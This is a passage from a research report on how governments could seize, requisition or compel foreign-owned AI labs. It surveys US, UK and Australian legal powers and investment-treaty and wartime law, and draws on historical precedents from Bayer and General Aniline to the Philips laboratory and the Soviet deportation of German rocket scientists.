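No court decided the question, because the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat by the Friday deadline, Lawfare reported. It punished Anthropic in other ways. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California permanently blocked one of the two supply-chain designations, along with Hegseth's order that defense contractors stop doing business with the company. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, so the Pentagon can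 keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). By May the Pentagon had agreed terms with Google, xAI and six other companies for its classified systems, which gave it less reason to force Anthropic to work for it.

A government would have a weaker case for ordering a lab to train a new frontier model than for either of these demands. The model would not exist yet, and a lab that trains models only for its own use could say that it does not provide this service to anyone. A company that already sells custom model development would find that harder to argue. But a government can still use an order that might fail in court as a threat. Baker notes that merely having a possible power available can be enough for a government to get a result through consultation.

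In all of this, a home state was also acting on its own company. Anthropic's headquarters and leadership were under American jurisdiction, which made it an easier target than a branch office would be for a host state. In June the same government showed how much faster a prohibition works. On June 12 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to deny two new models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer until the department lifted the restriction on June 30. With that kind of power, a home state could cut off a London office's access well before the host state had organized any research.

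### Confiscation under American emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the law behind most American sanctions. It lets the president "direct and compel" the use or transfer of property in which any foreign country or national has an interest. A Chinese company's American lab would count as such property. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. Anyone who willfully disobeys an order under the act faces up to 20 years in prison.

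Confiscation requires more than a declared emergency. Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the United States must be engaged in armed hostilities or have been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals. The president must also determine that the property's owner planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. The president can then transfer the property to any agency or person to use for the benefit of the United States. President George W. Bush used this power on Iraqi government property in 2003. A private AI company is a less obvious target than an enemy government, and the president would have to find that the company itself had helped with the hostilities or attack. The older Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 has no such test for foreign-owned property, but since 1977 presidents have been able to invoke it for new purposes only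 in wartime.

The emergency law gives no authority over ordinary travel, so it couldn't support a Chinese-style exit ban on researchers. It also exempts the import and export of information and informational materials in any format. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block the first Trump administration's orders against TikTok, and a lab might try the same argument for model weights. The statute doesn't create a right to judicial review, but TikTok's success suggests that foreign-owned companies can still challenge orders in court.

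### British powers over a London lab

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act, *Emergency powers*, contains the most drastic British powers that could be used against Google DeepMind. Ministers can make emergency regulations that do almost anything an act of Parliament could do, including requisitioning or confiscating property "with or without compensation". The regulations can also require people and organizations to carry out functions, and ban movement to or from a specified place. A government could use these powers to occupy DeepMind's offices, put an official in charge and perhaps keep researchers from traveling.

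An emergency must first have occurred or be about to occur. The definition covers war, terrorism, and events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, for instance by disrupting communications or energy supplies. Falling behind in AI does not qualify, though an ongoing cyberattack by a hostile state might. The regulations must also be urgent, proportionate and compatible with human rights law. They lapse after 30 days, or within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them. Ministers can then make new ones, but a two-year research program would need about 24 consecutive sets.

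The regulations cannot require military service or prohibit strikes. The union that DeepMind's staff have been trying to get recognized could therefore lawfully stop work on a program that ministers had ordered. The maximum prison sentence for disobeying the regulations is three months, which may not deter a senior researcher who could then take a job abroad. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* calls Part 2 a last resort, and ministers did not use it even for Covid-19.

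The National Security and Investment Act applies in peacetime, but only to deals. Ministers can examine a transaction that gives someone control of a company or of an asset such as source code, and then block it, unwind it or attach conditions. They can also appoint a person to run or supervise the business. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, and ordered Chinese-owned Nexperia to sell most of a Welsh chip factory. Ministers cannot review deals completed before November 12, 2020, which rules out Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind.

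The act covers transfers inside a corporate group, so if Google later moved DeepMind's code to another subsidiary in anticipation of trouble, a minister could try to block the transfer. Google could answer that nobody was gaining control of anything, because its other companies already had full rights to use the code. The act does not treat employees as assets, so Google could still offer its London staff jobs in California.

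Notices under the Investigatory Powers Act come closest to China's intelligence law. A national security notice can require a telecommunications operator in the United Kingdom to provide services or facilities that help an intelligence service work more effectively. Neither the operator nor its employees may reveal the notice without the minister's permission, so staff in London, like staff in Beijing, could be barred from telling headquarters about it. The act's broad definition of an operator clearly covers Google, but a research lab with no online service of its own might not qualify. Unlike in China, a judicial commissioner (a serving or former senior judge) must approve the notice, and the company can ask for a review or go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

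The other kind, a technical capability notice, requires an operator to be able to carry out surveillance warrants. A foreign company might resist one as Apple did. After reports in early 2025 that the government had ordered it to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British users and challenged the government in the tribunal, which refused to keep the existence of the case secret. Google would lose far more by closing DeepMind's London office than Apple did by giving up a feature in one country.

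None of these three laws gives ministers a straightforward peacetime power to nationalize DeepMind. Parliament could create one quickly. In April 2025 it passed a law in a single day to let ministers direct British Steel. The current limits would therefore restrain a minister acting alone much more than a government with a parliamentary majority.

### Australia's power to order new capabilities

Australia has gone further than most countries in putting a duty to build new capabilities into law. Under the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Act 2018, agencies can ask a communications provider for voluntary help, or issue a notice that compels help the provider can already give. The attorney-general, with the communications minister's approval, can also issue a technical capability notice, which requires the provider to develop a new ability to help.

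"Provider" includes anyone who develops software likely to be used with an online service that has users in Australia, which probably covers every company with a popular chatbot. Critics feared that individual engineers would receive secret orders, but the Australian government has said the law is aimed at companies, not their employees. The demand must be reasonable, proportionate and technically feasible, and must relate to serious crime or national security. It cannot require a provider to introduce a "systemic weakness", such as a flaw that would expose other users. A provider that receives a capability notice can have a technical expert and a retired judge assess it. Courts can review whether the notice is lawful, but not whether it was wise. Unauthorized disclosure is punishable by up to five years in prison.

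A provider has a defense against the penalty if the notice requires it to do something in another country that would break that country's law. If American rules banned a certain kind of AI training, a foreign company could use this defense to refuse to carry it out in California, but not to refuse work that the notice required its engineers to do in Sydney.

The law is still a weak basis for breakout. It was written to help police and spies with particular investigations and operations, such as reading a suspect's messages, and a court would probably find that training a general-purpose frontier model went far beyond that. But it shows that a democracy can compel companies to create new software in peacetime, a question the American dispute left open.

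### The conditions for a lawful taking

International law allows a government to expropriate foreign-owned property under certain conditions. Most investment treaties (agreements in which states promise to protect each other's investors) set four, and customary law has similar ones.

The taking must serve a public purpose. Arbitrators usually accept the government's word on this, and national security would nearly always qualify. In *ADC v. Hungary* (2006), however, a tribunal found no real public interest behind the takeover of an airport business. The government must not discriminate, so a decree that applied only to American labs would be open to challenge. It must follow due process, which means reasonable notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. It must also pay compensation, normally the market value just before the taking. American diplomats have insisted since 1938 that payment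 be "prompt, adequate and effective". Many developing countries preferred "appropriate" compensation, the term the UN General Assembly adopted in 1962.

A government that pays in full may still have acted unlawfully if it broke one of the other conditions, and may then owe more. The tribunal in the Hungarian case awarded the airport's later, higher value because the taking was unlawful. For an AI lab whose value was rising quickly, the difference could be billions.

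Expropriation law offers much less protection when a host state acquires a lab's technology or staff without openly seizing the lab. If the state secretly copies the lab's model weights, the company still has the weights, and tribunals generally require a near-total loss of an investment's value or use before they find an indirect expropriation. The company might have a better claim for unfair treatment. If the state hires the researchers by offering better pay, the company may have no claim.

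Treaty protection also has gaps. The United States has no bilateral investment treaty with China or the United Kingdom. If China seized a Microsoft lab, Microsoft would have to rely on Chinese courts, diplomatic pressure, or a treaty with a third country through which it held its investment. Google could challenge a British seizure under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects companies' property whatever their nationality, but the European Court of Human Rights gives governments considerable latitude. In 2012 it rejected a claim by shareholders of Northern Rock, a failed bank that Britain had nationalized without paying them anything. The shareholders argued that the valuation unfairly ignored the state support keeping the bank in business. The owner of a financially sound lab would have a much stronger claim.

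Many treaties also have exceptions for essential security interests. Some apply if the state "considers" its action necessary, which leaves arbitrators little to examine beyond whether the state acted in good faith. Others let arbitrators decide whether the action was necessary.

### What a claim against India took

A dispute over Indian satellites illustrates the security exception and the timing. In 2005 Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, agreed to lease satellite capacity to Devas, an Indian company with foreign investors. In February 2011 the Indian government decided to annul the contract, partly because it wanted the radio spectrum for the military. Devas investors based in Mauritius brought a claim under the investment treaty between India and Mauritius.

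In July 2016, the tribunal accepted that India's security interests justified taking the part of the spectrum reserved for military needs, which it put at 60 percent, but held that India had expropriated the investors' interest in the rest. A second decision in October 2020 set the compensation at about $111 million plus interest. India maintained that Devas had won the contract by fraud, and India's Supreme Court agreed in 2022. Devas and its investors were still trying to enforce a related, larger award against Antrix in June 2025, when the US Supreme Court let that case continue.

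India therefore had the use of the spectrum for five years and five months before the tribunal found it liable, and for nine years and eight months before it knew what it owed. If a host state seized an AI lab on January 1, 2027, and the case moved at the same speed, the tribunal would find the host liable in June 2032 and set the compensation in September 2036. Interest would make up for some of the delay, so the seizure might still be expensive. But every model the lab had in 2027 would be obsolete, and the host could not return what it had learned from the lab's researchers.

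Faster or stronger remedies exist, but they are limited in practice. A tribunal can recommend interim measures while a case continues, and some tribunals can order a state to return property. But the standard American investment treaty lets the state pay money instead, and the main convention on investment arbitration requires other countries' courts to enforce only the monetary part of an award. A government that badly wanted a lab's capabilities could take them and argue about compensation later.

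### Enemy companies and enemy staff in wartime

If the host and home states were at war, the host could freeze the enemy company's property on its own territory and appoint a custodian to manage it. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may keep private enemy property permanently, but governments have often done so. The law protects people more firmly than property, and the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 covers civilians in the hands of a hostile state of which they are not nationals.

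If China and the United States went to war, American researchers at a US-owned lab in Beijing could ask to leave under Article 35 of the Fourth Geneva Convention. China could refuse only if their departure was contrary to its national interests, and they could have a refusal reconsidered by a court or administrative board. China could plausibly claim that an AI expert's departure was contrary to its interests. But Article 40 would prohibit China from making the researchers do military work. Enemy nationals may be compelled to do only work that is normally necessary for people's food, shelter, clothing, transport and health, and that is not directly related to military operations.

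The same article does not cover their Chinese colleagues, because the convention does not protect citizens from their own government. Those colleagues would be subject to China's mobilization law. A host would have reason to let the foreigners leave and keep its own citizens, who could be most of the staff.

### Labs in occupied territory

A state that gains control of a lab by invading the territory around it is an occupying power rather than a host state in the usual sense, and different rules apply. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, it must respect private property and may not confiscate it (Article 46). It may requisition goods and services only for the needs of its occupying army, in proportion to the country's resources, and must pay for them (Article 52).

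Article 53 of the Hague Regulations makes an exception for equipment that transmits news and for munitions of war of all kinds. An occupier may seize these even when they are privately owned, if it returns them and settles compensation when peace is made. The drafters had telegraphs and rifles in mind, but an occupier might argue that a data center fits either category. Model weights are harder to classify, and returning them after the war would do little good if the occupier had already copied them.

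Article 49 of the Fourth Geneva Convention bans the forcible transfer or deportation of protected people from occupied territory, whatever the motive. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that force includes threats and the exploitation of coercive circumstances, so signed employment contracts would not necessarily be a defence for an occupier. Article 51 lets an occupier compel adults to work, but only for the needs of the occupying army, public utilities, or the feeding, sheltering, clothing, transport or health of the local population. The work must be inside the occupied territory and fairly paid, and the occupier may not make people take part in military operations.

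If China occupied Taiwan, these rules would forbid it to move Taiwanese engineers to Shenzhen against their will or force them to build military AI in Taipei. Unlawful deportation is a grave breach of the convention, and every state party must prosecute or extradite suspects. But the Chinese government regards Taiwan as part of China, so it would probably deny that there was an occupation and treat the engineers as Chinese citizens with the same duties as any others.

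## Enemy-owned companies and patents in the two world wars

Governments at war have often taken over businesses on their territory that belonged to enemy nationals. The United States did this to German companies in both world wars, and Germany did it to American companies from 1941. These takeovers are the largest set of rough precedents for seizing a foreign-owned AI lab, and they show in some detail how a host state does it. They are a weaker guide to how much a host would gain, because most of the targets were factories or collections of patents, and the best-known cases drew attention through lawsuits or scandals.

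The table includes the research laboratory of Philips, a Dutch electronics company. Germany controlled it as an occupier, not as a host state, but the laboratory is the only one of the six entries that mainly did research.

| What the state took | Who ran it | Managers and staff | What it produced | When the owner got it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer's American business, 1918 | The US custodian, then an American buyer | Authorities arrested five officials | Drugs and dyes | Never, though Bayer bought part of the successor business in 1994 |
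| German chemical patents, 1919 | The Chemical Foundation | None came with the patents | Licenses for American firms | Never |
| General Aniline and Film, 1942 | Directors chosen by the US government, until 1965 | Officials removed senior executives | Dyes, chemicals, film and cameras | Never, though a Swiss claimant shared the sale proceeds |
| Ford-Werke, Cologne, 1941 | One of its own managers, as custodian | Mostly stayed, alongside forced laborers | Military trucks | After Germany's defeat |
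| Opel, 1941 | A member of its supervisory board, as custodian | Mostly stayed, alongside forced laborers | Trucks and aircraft parts | 1948 |
| Philips research laboratory, 1940 | Dutch managers under German administrators | Stayed, and grew in number | Ordinary research, and little of what the Germans ordered | September 1944 |

### The American custodian and the sale of Bayer

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act on October 6, 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. The act created an Alien Property Custodian, and President Wilson gave the job to A. Mitchell Palmer, a former congressman. At first Palmer was only supposed to look after the property he took, and he could sell it only to prevent waste. The U.S. Supreme Court later described the original custodian as "a mere conservator". In March 1918, Congress let him sell enemy property as if he owned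 it outright. A host state that says it will merely hold a foreign company's assets in trust could change its terms just as quickly.

One of Palmer's main targets was Bayer, the German maker of aspirin, which produced drugs and dyes at a factory in Rensselaer, New York. His agents took the factory and the company's American patents. That autumn, authorities arrested five Bayer officials for diverting profits to a shell company in Rhode Island so that Bayer could resume business after the war, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The Colors of War* (2026). In December, a month after the fighting ended, Palmer sold the business and about 1,200 patents to Sterling Products, an American medicine company, for more than $5 million.

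Sterling bought everything the US government had seized from Bayer. It could sell aspirin but struggled to make some of Bayer's other drugs because it lacked the know-how. In 1923 it agreed to split a subsidiary's profits with Bayer in return for technical help.

### The Chemical Foundation

During the war, the Federal Trade Commission licensed enemy-owned patents to American firms, so they could use German patents before the custodian sold them. By the end of the war, American firms were making about 90 percent of the dyes the country needed. But they worried that a peace treaty or Congress might return the patents to their German owners.

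The custodian's staff and the dye manufacturers worked out a solution in January 1919. The manufacturers would pay for a new corporation, the Chemical Foundation, which would buy the patents in a private sale and license them to any qualified American company on equal terms. The US government would get free licenses. At one meeting somebody pointed out that a patent cost about $50 to obtain, and the custodian's patent lawyer suggested a total price of $250,000. Nobody knew how many patents there were, and guesses ranged from 1,000 to 3,000. Lawyers for the manufacturers then went through the Patent Office's records and listed the patents to seize.

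The foundation acquired about 4,700 patents and enough trademarks and copyrights to bring the total above 6,000. It paid $271,850, or less than $60 per patent. In the previous year, licenses on a small number of the same patents had earned $300,000. Francis Garvan signed the sale for the government. He had just succeeded Palmer as custodian and was also president of the foundation.

Much of this comes from the government's case against the foundation, as summarized in the Third Circuit's *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1925). President Harding ordered the lawsuit in 1922, when senators were saying that the patents were worth $20 million, according to the Auckland Star's *German Patents* (1922). The appeals court rejected the government's claim of a conspiracy to create a monopoly, but noted that the evidence on the negotiations and the price was mostly undisputed.

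The government lost in all three courts. In 1926 the Supreme Court was willing to assume that the price was far below the patents' value and that the same people had acted for both buyer and seller. It upheld the sale anyway, because the Constitution did not stop Congress from confiscating enemy property without compensation. A 1928 law allowed German owners to recover seized property that the custodian still held, but he had already sold the patents.

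### What the patents left out

Palmer wanted the patents for more than the profits from dyes. In 1919 articles for The Saturday Evening Post, he argued that no other industry employed so many highly trained scientists or gave them such an incentive to do research. But the patents did not contain those scientists' skills. According to the Saturday Evening Post article, they described processes in general terms and were written for readers who already knew how German chemists worked.

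DuPont, an explosives company that had moved into dyes during the war, made the same complaint more bitterly in 1921. It said many of the patent records were incomplete or misleading, and so cunningly written that "only a German chemist can put them into practical use" (quoted in *German Dye Tricks Baffle Americans*). DuPont had a motive for saying so, since German prosecutors were accusing its new employees of betraying trade secrets. The fact that it hired them is therefore better evidence that the patents were hard to use than its statement is.

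In 1920 a DuPont representative in Switzerland recruited four chemists from Bayer in Germany, at $25,000 a year each (around $450,000 in today's money). Dutch officials stopped a trunk of documents and drawings at the border and sent it back to Cologne, where prosecutors issued arrest warrants for all four, according to *Germans Call for Arrest of Chemists Who Fled to America*. Two of the chemists reached New York by ship, but the US government had to intervene before they could land. German police kept the other two under heavy surveillance, but in 1921 American soldiers escorted them into the US-occupied part of Germany, and they sailed from there.

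The US government had made this shortage worse. Palmer and Garvan (1919) complained that the country was "flooded with German chemists", and during the war officials interned some of the Germans who ran dye companies. Few German scientists wanted to come to America afterwards. However, Steen's *Confiscated commerce* describes how many skilled employees of American firms that had imported German chemicals lost their jobs when imports collapsed and went to work for the new domestic manufacturers.

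It is hard to say how much the four Bayer chemists contributed. DuPont soon became the country's leading dye maker, but high tariffs also kept German competitors out. DuPont said that American chemists had already solved many of the problems, and that it needed Germany mainly for people with manufacturing experience. A government would be in a similar position if it had an AI lab's published papers and perhaps its code, but nobody who had managed a large training run. Later statistical studies found that the seized patents encouraged American invention in the long run, but a state attempting breakout would probably want results sooner.

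Nitrogen chemistry took longer to master. The German company BASF had developed the Haber-Bosch process, which combines nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure to make ammonia for fertilizers and explosives. *First Steps* (Travis, 2021) reports that BASF refused to license the process after the war. In 1919 the US Army's nitrate division sponsored a laboratory to work on the problem, and American officers visited BASF's plant in French-occupied Germany, where they probably took catalyst samples without permission.

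Even with the samples and the German patents, the laboratory needed more than five years to solve most of the technical problems. Its model plant made three tons of ammonia a day, too little to produce fertilizer economically. DuPont entered the business on a large scale only after it acquired an Italian process in 1927, following aggressive litigation. The country had other sources of nitrogen, so the delay may partly reflect a lack of urgency.

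### General Aniline and Film

In 1942 the US government took over a working company, General Aniline and Film (GAF), which made dyes, chemicals, cameras and photographic film. One of its factories was the Rensselaer dye works that Palmer had taken from Bayer in 1918 and that had since come back under German influence. GAF's official owner was Swiss, but American officials believed this holding company was a front for I.G. Farben, the German chemical giant that Bayer had joined in 1925. German firms commonly hid their American holdings in the decade before the war, and they found foreign cartel partners especially useful for this, as Berman explained during the war in *Cartels and Enemy Property*.

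The Treasury removed senior GAF executives whom it considered too close to I.G. Farben, and the new custodian, Leo Crowley, took over the company's shares. Time's *Clean Slate at Aniline* reported that GAF was by then "in good hands" and that Crowley had moved on to other seizures, including I.G. Farben's half of a company that held magnesium patents.

The government then kept GAF for 23 years. In 1957 Switzerland took the ownership dispute to the International Court of Justice, which declined to decide it because the Swiss company had not finished suing in American courts. *Time* reported that GAF had assets of $163 million at the time and had sold $133 million of goods the previous year. The two sides eventually agreed to sell the company and share the proceeds. The 1965 sale brought in more than $329 million, according to the Court of Claims' *J. Robert Bonnar et al. v. the United States*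 (1971).

GAF shows that a government can keep a seized technology company going for decades while lawyers argue about who owns it. It is unclear whether the government ran GAF well, because private owners might have done better in the booming postwar economy. GAF's factories were also in the United States, so its foreign owners could not switch off the equipment. DeepMind's London office would lack that advantage if Google cut it off.

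GAF was the largest of the 434 enemy companies that the United States seized in that war and the one it held longest, according to Time. The government issued 19,555 seizure orders between 1942 and 1953, for patents, real estate and personal belongings as well as businesses, according to the National Archives' *Office of Alien Property Records (RG 131)*. *Confiscation is always a dirty business*, a paper on the American seizures, points out that the government issued most of these orders after Germany had surrendered. In 1948 Congress linked the seized assets to compensation for American war claims. Seizure had therefore become routine, but many of the orders had nothing to do with obtaining technology for the war.

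### American car factories in Germany

Germany was more careful with appearances. It froze American companies' assets in June 1941, within two weeks of an American freeze on German assets. On December 11, the day it declared war on the United States, it put the companies under a Reich commissioner for enemy property. According to *German Administration of American Companies 1940-1945* (Bradsher, 2000), the commissioner considered himself a trustee who would return each company to its owner after the war with proper accounts. He appointed a custodian for each company to run it for the benefit of the war effort and submit a profit statement and balance sheet every six months. By mid-1943 these custodians were running 35 American companies and 24 banks in Germany itself.

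The commissioner usually chose a German who was already a director or manager of the firm as custodian, though the security police had to approve the candidate's politics. At Opel, General Motors' German subsidiary, the custodian was Carl Luer, a Nazi who had long sat on the supervisory board. At Ford-Werke in Cologne it was Robert Schmidt, a company manager. The same people kept running the plants but stopped reporting to Detroit, so the German state didn't need to bring in outsiders who would have had to learn the business.

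Ford-Werke and Opel made trucks for the German military, and Opel also made aircraft parts. Both companies used forced laborers, including prisoners of war and civilians from occupied countries. An AI lab could not replace missing researchers this way, so the factories' output is weak evidence of whether a lab would keep working.

Ford-Werke may have been helping the German state without its owner's knowledge well before the seizure. In December 1945, *Nazi Duplicity*, a newspaper account of an investigation by the occupation authorities, reported that the subsidiary had set up a special war plant on orders from the German high command. The subsidiary reportedly hid the work from its British and American shareholders by putting it in another company with a different name. If that is right, a host government obtained secret military production from a foreign-owned firm in peacetime, with the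 help of local managers and without having to seize it.

How much the American headquarters knew and could have prevented is still disputed. Ford's own 2001 study concluded that the company lost contact with and control of Ford-Werke after the 1941 seizure, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ford Releases Nazi Labor Report*. Understanding Society's *Forced labor and multinational corporations* (2021) notes that independent historians reached quite different findings. The historian Henry Ashby Turner, who wrote a book on Opel under the Nazis, had earlier directed a company-sponsored review of General Motors' archives, according to the same article. That gave him unusual access, but readers may reasonably want to compare his account with another historian's.

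The American owners got most of their property back because Germany lost and American troops occupied much of the country. Ford never lost legal ownership, and General Motors resumed control of Opel in 1948. But in October 1945, the new authorities in Soviet-controlled Saxony took over an Opel-owned company and never returned control of it, according to an American claims ruling published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2014). The German commissioner's promise to give everything back was never really tested, because the occupying armies made that decision instead.

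### The Philips laboratory under occupation

Philips had feared a war since 1934 and had plans to move equipment and staff out of Eindhoven, in the south of the Netherlands. When Germany invaded in May 1940, its army advanced too quickly for Philips to complete the move. Most of the company's directors escaped to England, but some of the laboratory's equipment got no further than Delft, and staff had to bring it back. Frits Philips, the founding family's representative on the board, stayed to run the Dutch factories under German administrators.

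The Germans mainly wanted radio equipment for their army. When deliveries fell short, they sent stricter supervisors, including a former director of the German electrical company AEG in 1943 and an engineer from the German radio company Telefunken in 1944. The factories were useful enough to Germany that Allied aircraft bombed them in December 1942. During the strikes of April and May 1943, the occupiers threatened arrested strikers with death, according to Philips' *The April-May strikes of 1943 in Eindhoven*.

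The research laboratory had an easier time, according to de Vries's (2005) history of it. The number of scientists rose from 108 to 151 during the occupation, but this was a misleading measure of the lab's strength because its research program shrank. The lab was hiring people to protect them from arrest or deportation, including the physicist Hendrik Casimir, who later became one of its directors.

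The scientists had to write reports in German for the administrators, and many were fake. One report persuaded the Germans that work on a Stirling engine (which runs on heat from an outside source) was about a new kind of fuel. German scientific publications later cited some of the invented results as serious findings. When the Germans commissioned research of their own, the lab's director, Gilles Holst, and a colleague called Verff drew up an elaborate plan to prove that the work would cause chaos throughout the organization.

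De Vries divides the lab's work during the occupation into four groups:

- The lab stopped work in fields such as infrared viewing and television, in some cases because the Germans could have put it to military use.
- It continued other projects in secret, including work on magnetic materials and a cyclotron (a type of particle accelerator).
- Research on radio, sound equipment and measuring instruments went on as normal.
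- Managers refused or scientists sabotaged German commissions in seven fields, including throat microphones and ultra-short-wave receivers.

The work the Germans had commissioned made some progress only towards the end, and Allied troops reached Eindhoven in September 1944 before the Germans could obtain the preliminary reports. Meanwhile, the scientists' own work went well. Some basic research was freer than it would have been in peacetime, and the company's technical journal was soon publishing results from the occupation years.

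The Philips lab's conduct under German occupation is the best historical evidence that researchers can appear to cooperate while giving a controlling state very little. It is a single case, though, and De Vries warns that reliable documents from the period are scarce. The account of which projects the lab stopped, hid or sabotaged comes from a survey that Verff wrote about a year after liberation, when everyone at Philips had good reason to remember their conduct as resistance. The radio work that continued as normal may also have helped the Germans more than the survey suggests.

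The Dutch scientists at Eindhoven had strong reasons to deceive an invader, whereas the German managers at Ford-Werke and Opel were working for their own country's government and kept producing trucks. Chinese researchers at Microsoft's lab in Beijing, or British ones at DeepMind, would in that respect be more like the German managers. They might refuse for other reasons, such as moral objections to the work or the hope of a career abroad, but neither the host nor their employer could assume that they would behave like the Dutch scientists.

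A host with strong AI companies of its own would also be harder to fool. Germany had plenty of electrical engineers who could have spotted a bogus report on radio valves, but it used the experts it sent from AEG and Telefunken to speed up factory production. Checking the research properly would have taken skilled people away from their own work, and a government short of AI researchers would face the same choice.

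## The Soviet removal of German scientists after 1945

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union moved German researchers to its own territory, with their families and much of their equipment, and kept some of them for more than ten years. Germany had not gone this far with the Dutch researchers at Philips. Soviet managers, trade union officials and policemen reported regularly on how the Germans worked, and several of the specialists later published memoirs. Few other cases show in as much detail what a state gets from scientists who work for it against their will.

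### Soviet-run institutes in Germany

The most valuable prize was the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, which Germany had fired at London and other cities. American troops reached its underground factory near Nordhausen first and shipped out about 100 missiles. More than 500 leading rocket engineers surrendered to the Americans, including Wernher von Braun, who had led the V-2's development. When Soviet engineers took over the area in July 1945, they found parts, test stands and staff who were mostly less senior.

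One of those engineers, Boris Chertok, set up an institute in the nearby town of Bleicherode to reconstruct the missile. He also sent recruiters into the American zone. They offered large salaries, food rations and the chance to stay in Germany, which von Braun's team had failed to get from the Americans, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. Few accepted. The most important recruit was Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on the V-2's control system. Chertok thought Gröttrup came mainly because he and his wife Irmgard wanted to stay in Germany.

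The Soviet state had so far relied on co-option, which worked well. Germans joined because the institutes offered food and jobs when both were scarce. The physicist Heinz Barwich, who had no job, three small children and a fourth on the way, later wrote that deciding to go to the Soviet Union itself had not been difficult. By October 1946, the Soviet-run missile works employed 733 Soviet specialists and at least 5,000 Germans, with Gröttrup as the German head. The works had already restarted V-2 production on a small scale.

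The missile works were in Germany, where the Allies had banned weapons development and agreed to dismantle the war industry. Soviet officials feared that the Western powers would accuse them of breaking these agreements and demand inspections, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow*. They also disliked having thousands of Germans, who could move around fairly freely, so close to secret projects. One motive for the removal was therefore to get a forbidden weapons program away from possible inspectors. This makes the removal more like breakout than most historical cases, although the ban applied only in Germany and the Soviet Union was free to build missiles at home.

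In April 1946 the Soviet government ordered its aviation ministry to bring more than 1,400 German engineers and workers to the Soviet Union. On May 13 Stalin signed a wider decree on missiles. It set up a committee to run all missile development, and ordered that the work in Germany end that year and its staff move to the Soviet Union. Officials hid this plan from the Germans and from many of their Soviet colleagues.

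### The night of October 21 to 22, 1946

Ivan Serov, the head of the Soviet secret police in Germany, organized the removal. It is usually called Operation Osoaviakhim, after a Soviet civil defense society. Serov relied on surprise to stop people from fleeing to the western zones. On the evening of October 21, Gröttrup and other senior Germans attended a meeting about improvements to the V-2 and then a party. The operation began at about four the next morning, while they were still at the party.

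Around 2,500 security officers, accompanied by soldiers, woke families across the Soviet zone. They handed out notices that the workplace was moving to the Soviet Union and that the whole family must be ready to leave. The notices promised the same conditions as skilled Soviet workers and stated that the job would last five years. Soldiers loaded the furniture, and 92 trains carried the families east. Gröttrup dictated a letter of protest on the way. When he asked when they could go home, Dmitry Ustinov, the minister in charge of missiles, joked that it would be when they could fly around the world in a rocket.

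Accounts differ on how many people the trains carried. The historian Christoph Mick's *Serving Two Dictators* gives some 2,300 experts for that night and about 3,000 for 1945 to 1947. Other accounts give 2,552 specialists and 4,008 relatives, or 6,560 people in total. The figures of 2,300 and 2,552 may cover different groups. Of the 2,552 specialists, 205 went to ministries for chemicals, oil, film and light industry. The other 2,347, very close to Mick's figure, went to the five ministries on Serov's planning list. The match could be a coincidence, though, and some of the 2,552 may have traveled on other dates.

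Only a small share of the Germans taken to the Soviet Union worked on missiles. RussianSpaceWeb, which draws on Russian records, counts 177 rocket specialists, while a broader count gives 302. According to Mick, nearly all the experts had technical training, but only a minority had a university degree. Many of the "German scientists" were engineers, technicians and skilled workers.

Britain complained to the Allied Control Council, through which the four occupying powers governed Germany, that the Soviets had taken 400 specialists from Berlin. The Americans and French supported the complaint, but the council postponed the matter because its members could not agree on whether the Germans had gone voluntarily. The Geneva Convention's ban on deporting people from occupied territory was not adopted until 1949.

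### Gorodomlya and the other sites

The move badly disrupted the work. Most of the rocket specialists belonged to NII-88, a new missile institute in a run-down artillery plant outside Moscow. Workers there unloaded equipment from Germany onto snow beside the railway, where it soon became scrap. Many drawings disappeared in transit or were taken by other ministries. Ministries also competed for the specialists, in what Gröttrup called a "cattle market", and as many as 30 of his former colleagues went to work for someone else.

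About half of the institute's Germans went straight to Gorodomlya, an island in a lake some 240 kilometers northwest of Moscow. The rest, including Gröttrup, lived in villas and holiday homes near the capital until officials started moving them to the island too in late summer 1947. By the beginning of 1949, 170 of the 172 Germans who worked for the armaments ministry were there. Kurt Magnus, a gyroscope specialist, called it a "Gulag-de-luxe". The Germans lived behind barbed wire and could leave only with a permit and a Soviet escort, but they also had a school, a theater group and a tennis court that they had built themselves.

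German aircraft engine designers went to Kuibyshev (now Samara), on the Volga. They included Ferdinand Brandner, an ardent Nazi who became one of the most cooperative deportees. Nearly 100 nuclear specialists had gone to the Soviet Union earlier, mostly in 1945, under pressure but without physical force.

The best known of the nuclear specialists was Manfred von Ardenne, a physicist and inventor from Berlin. He later wrote that nobody mentioned a bomb to him at first, and that he agreed to work on one because a Soviet bomb would create a balance of power. Mick doesn't believe him. East German officials kept a letter in which von Ardenne offered his services to the Americans, and he seems to have worked for the Soviet side because the Red Army got to Berlin first.

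The specialists returned in stages. The rocket engine group went home in 1950, and the Gorodomlya group left in December 1951, June 1952 and November 1953. Gröttrup was in the last of these parties. Most people on five-year contracts therefore stayed longer than five years. The last rocket specialists, who worked on subjects such as radar and guidance, stayed until 1958, according to *The Forgotten Rocketeers* (Kokonos and Johnson, 2019).

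### What the specialists produced

| Work | Dates | German part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-2 launches in the Soviet Union | From October 18, 1947 | Helped to assemble the missiles and correct their guidance | Eleven launches that autumn |
| R-1, a Soviet-made copy of the V-2 | First test flights in September 1948; problems until 1950 | Drawings, production advice, test equipment | A working missile, but already outdated |
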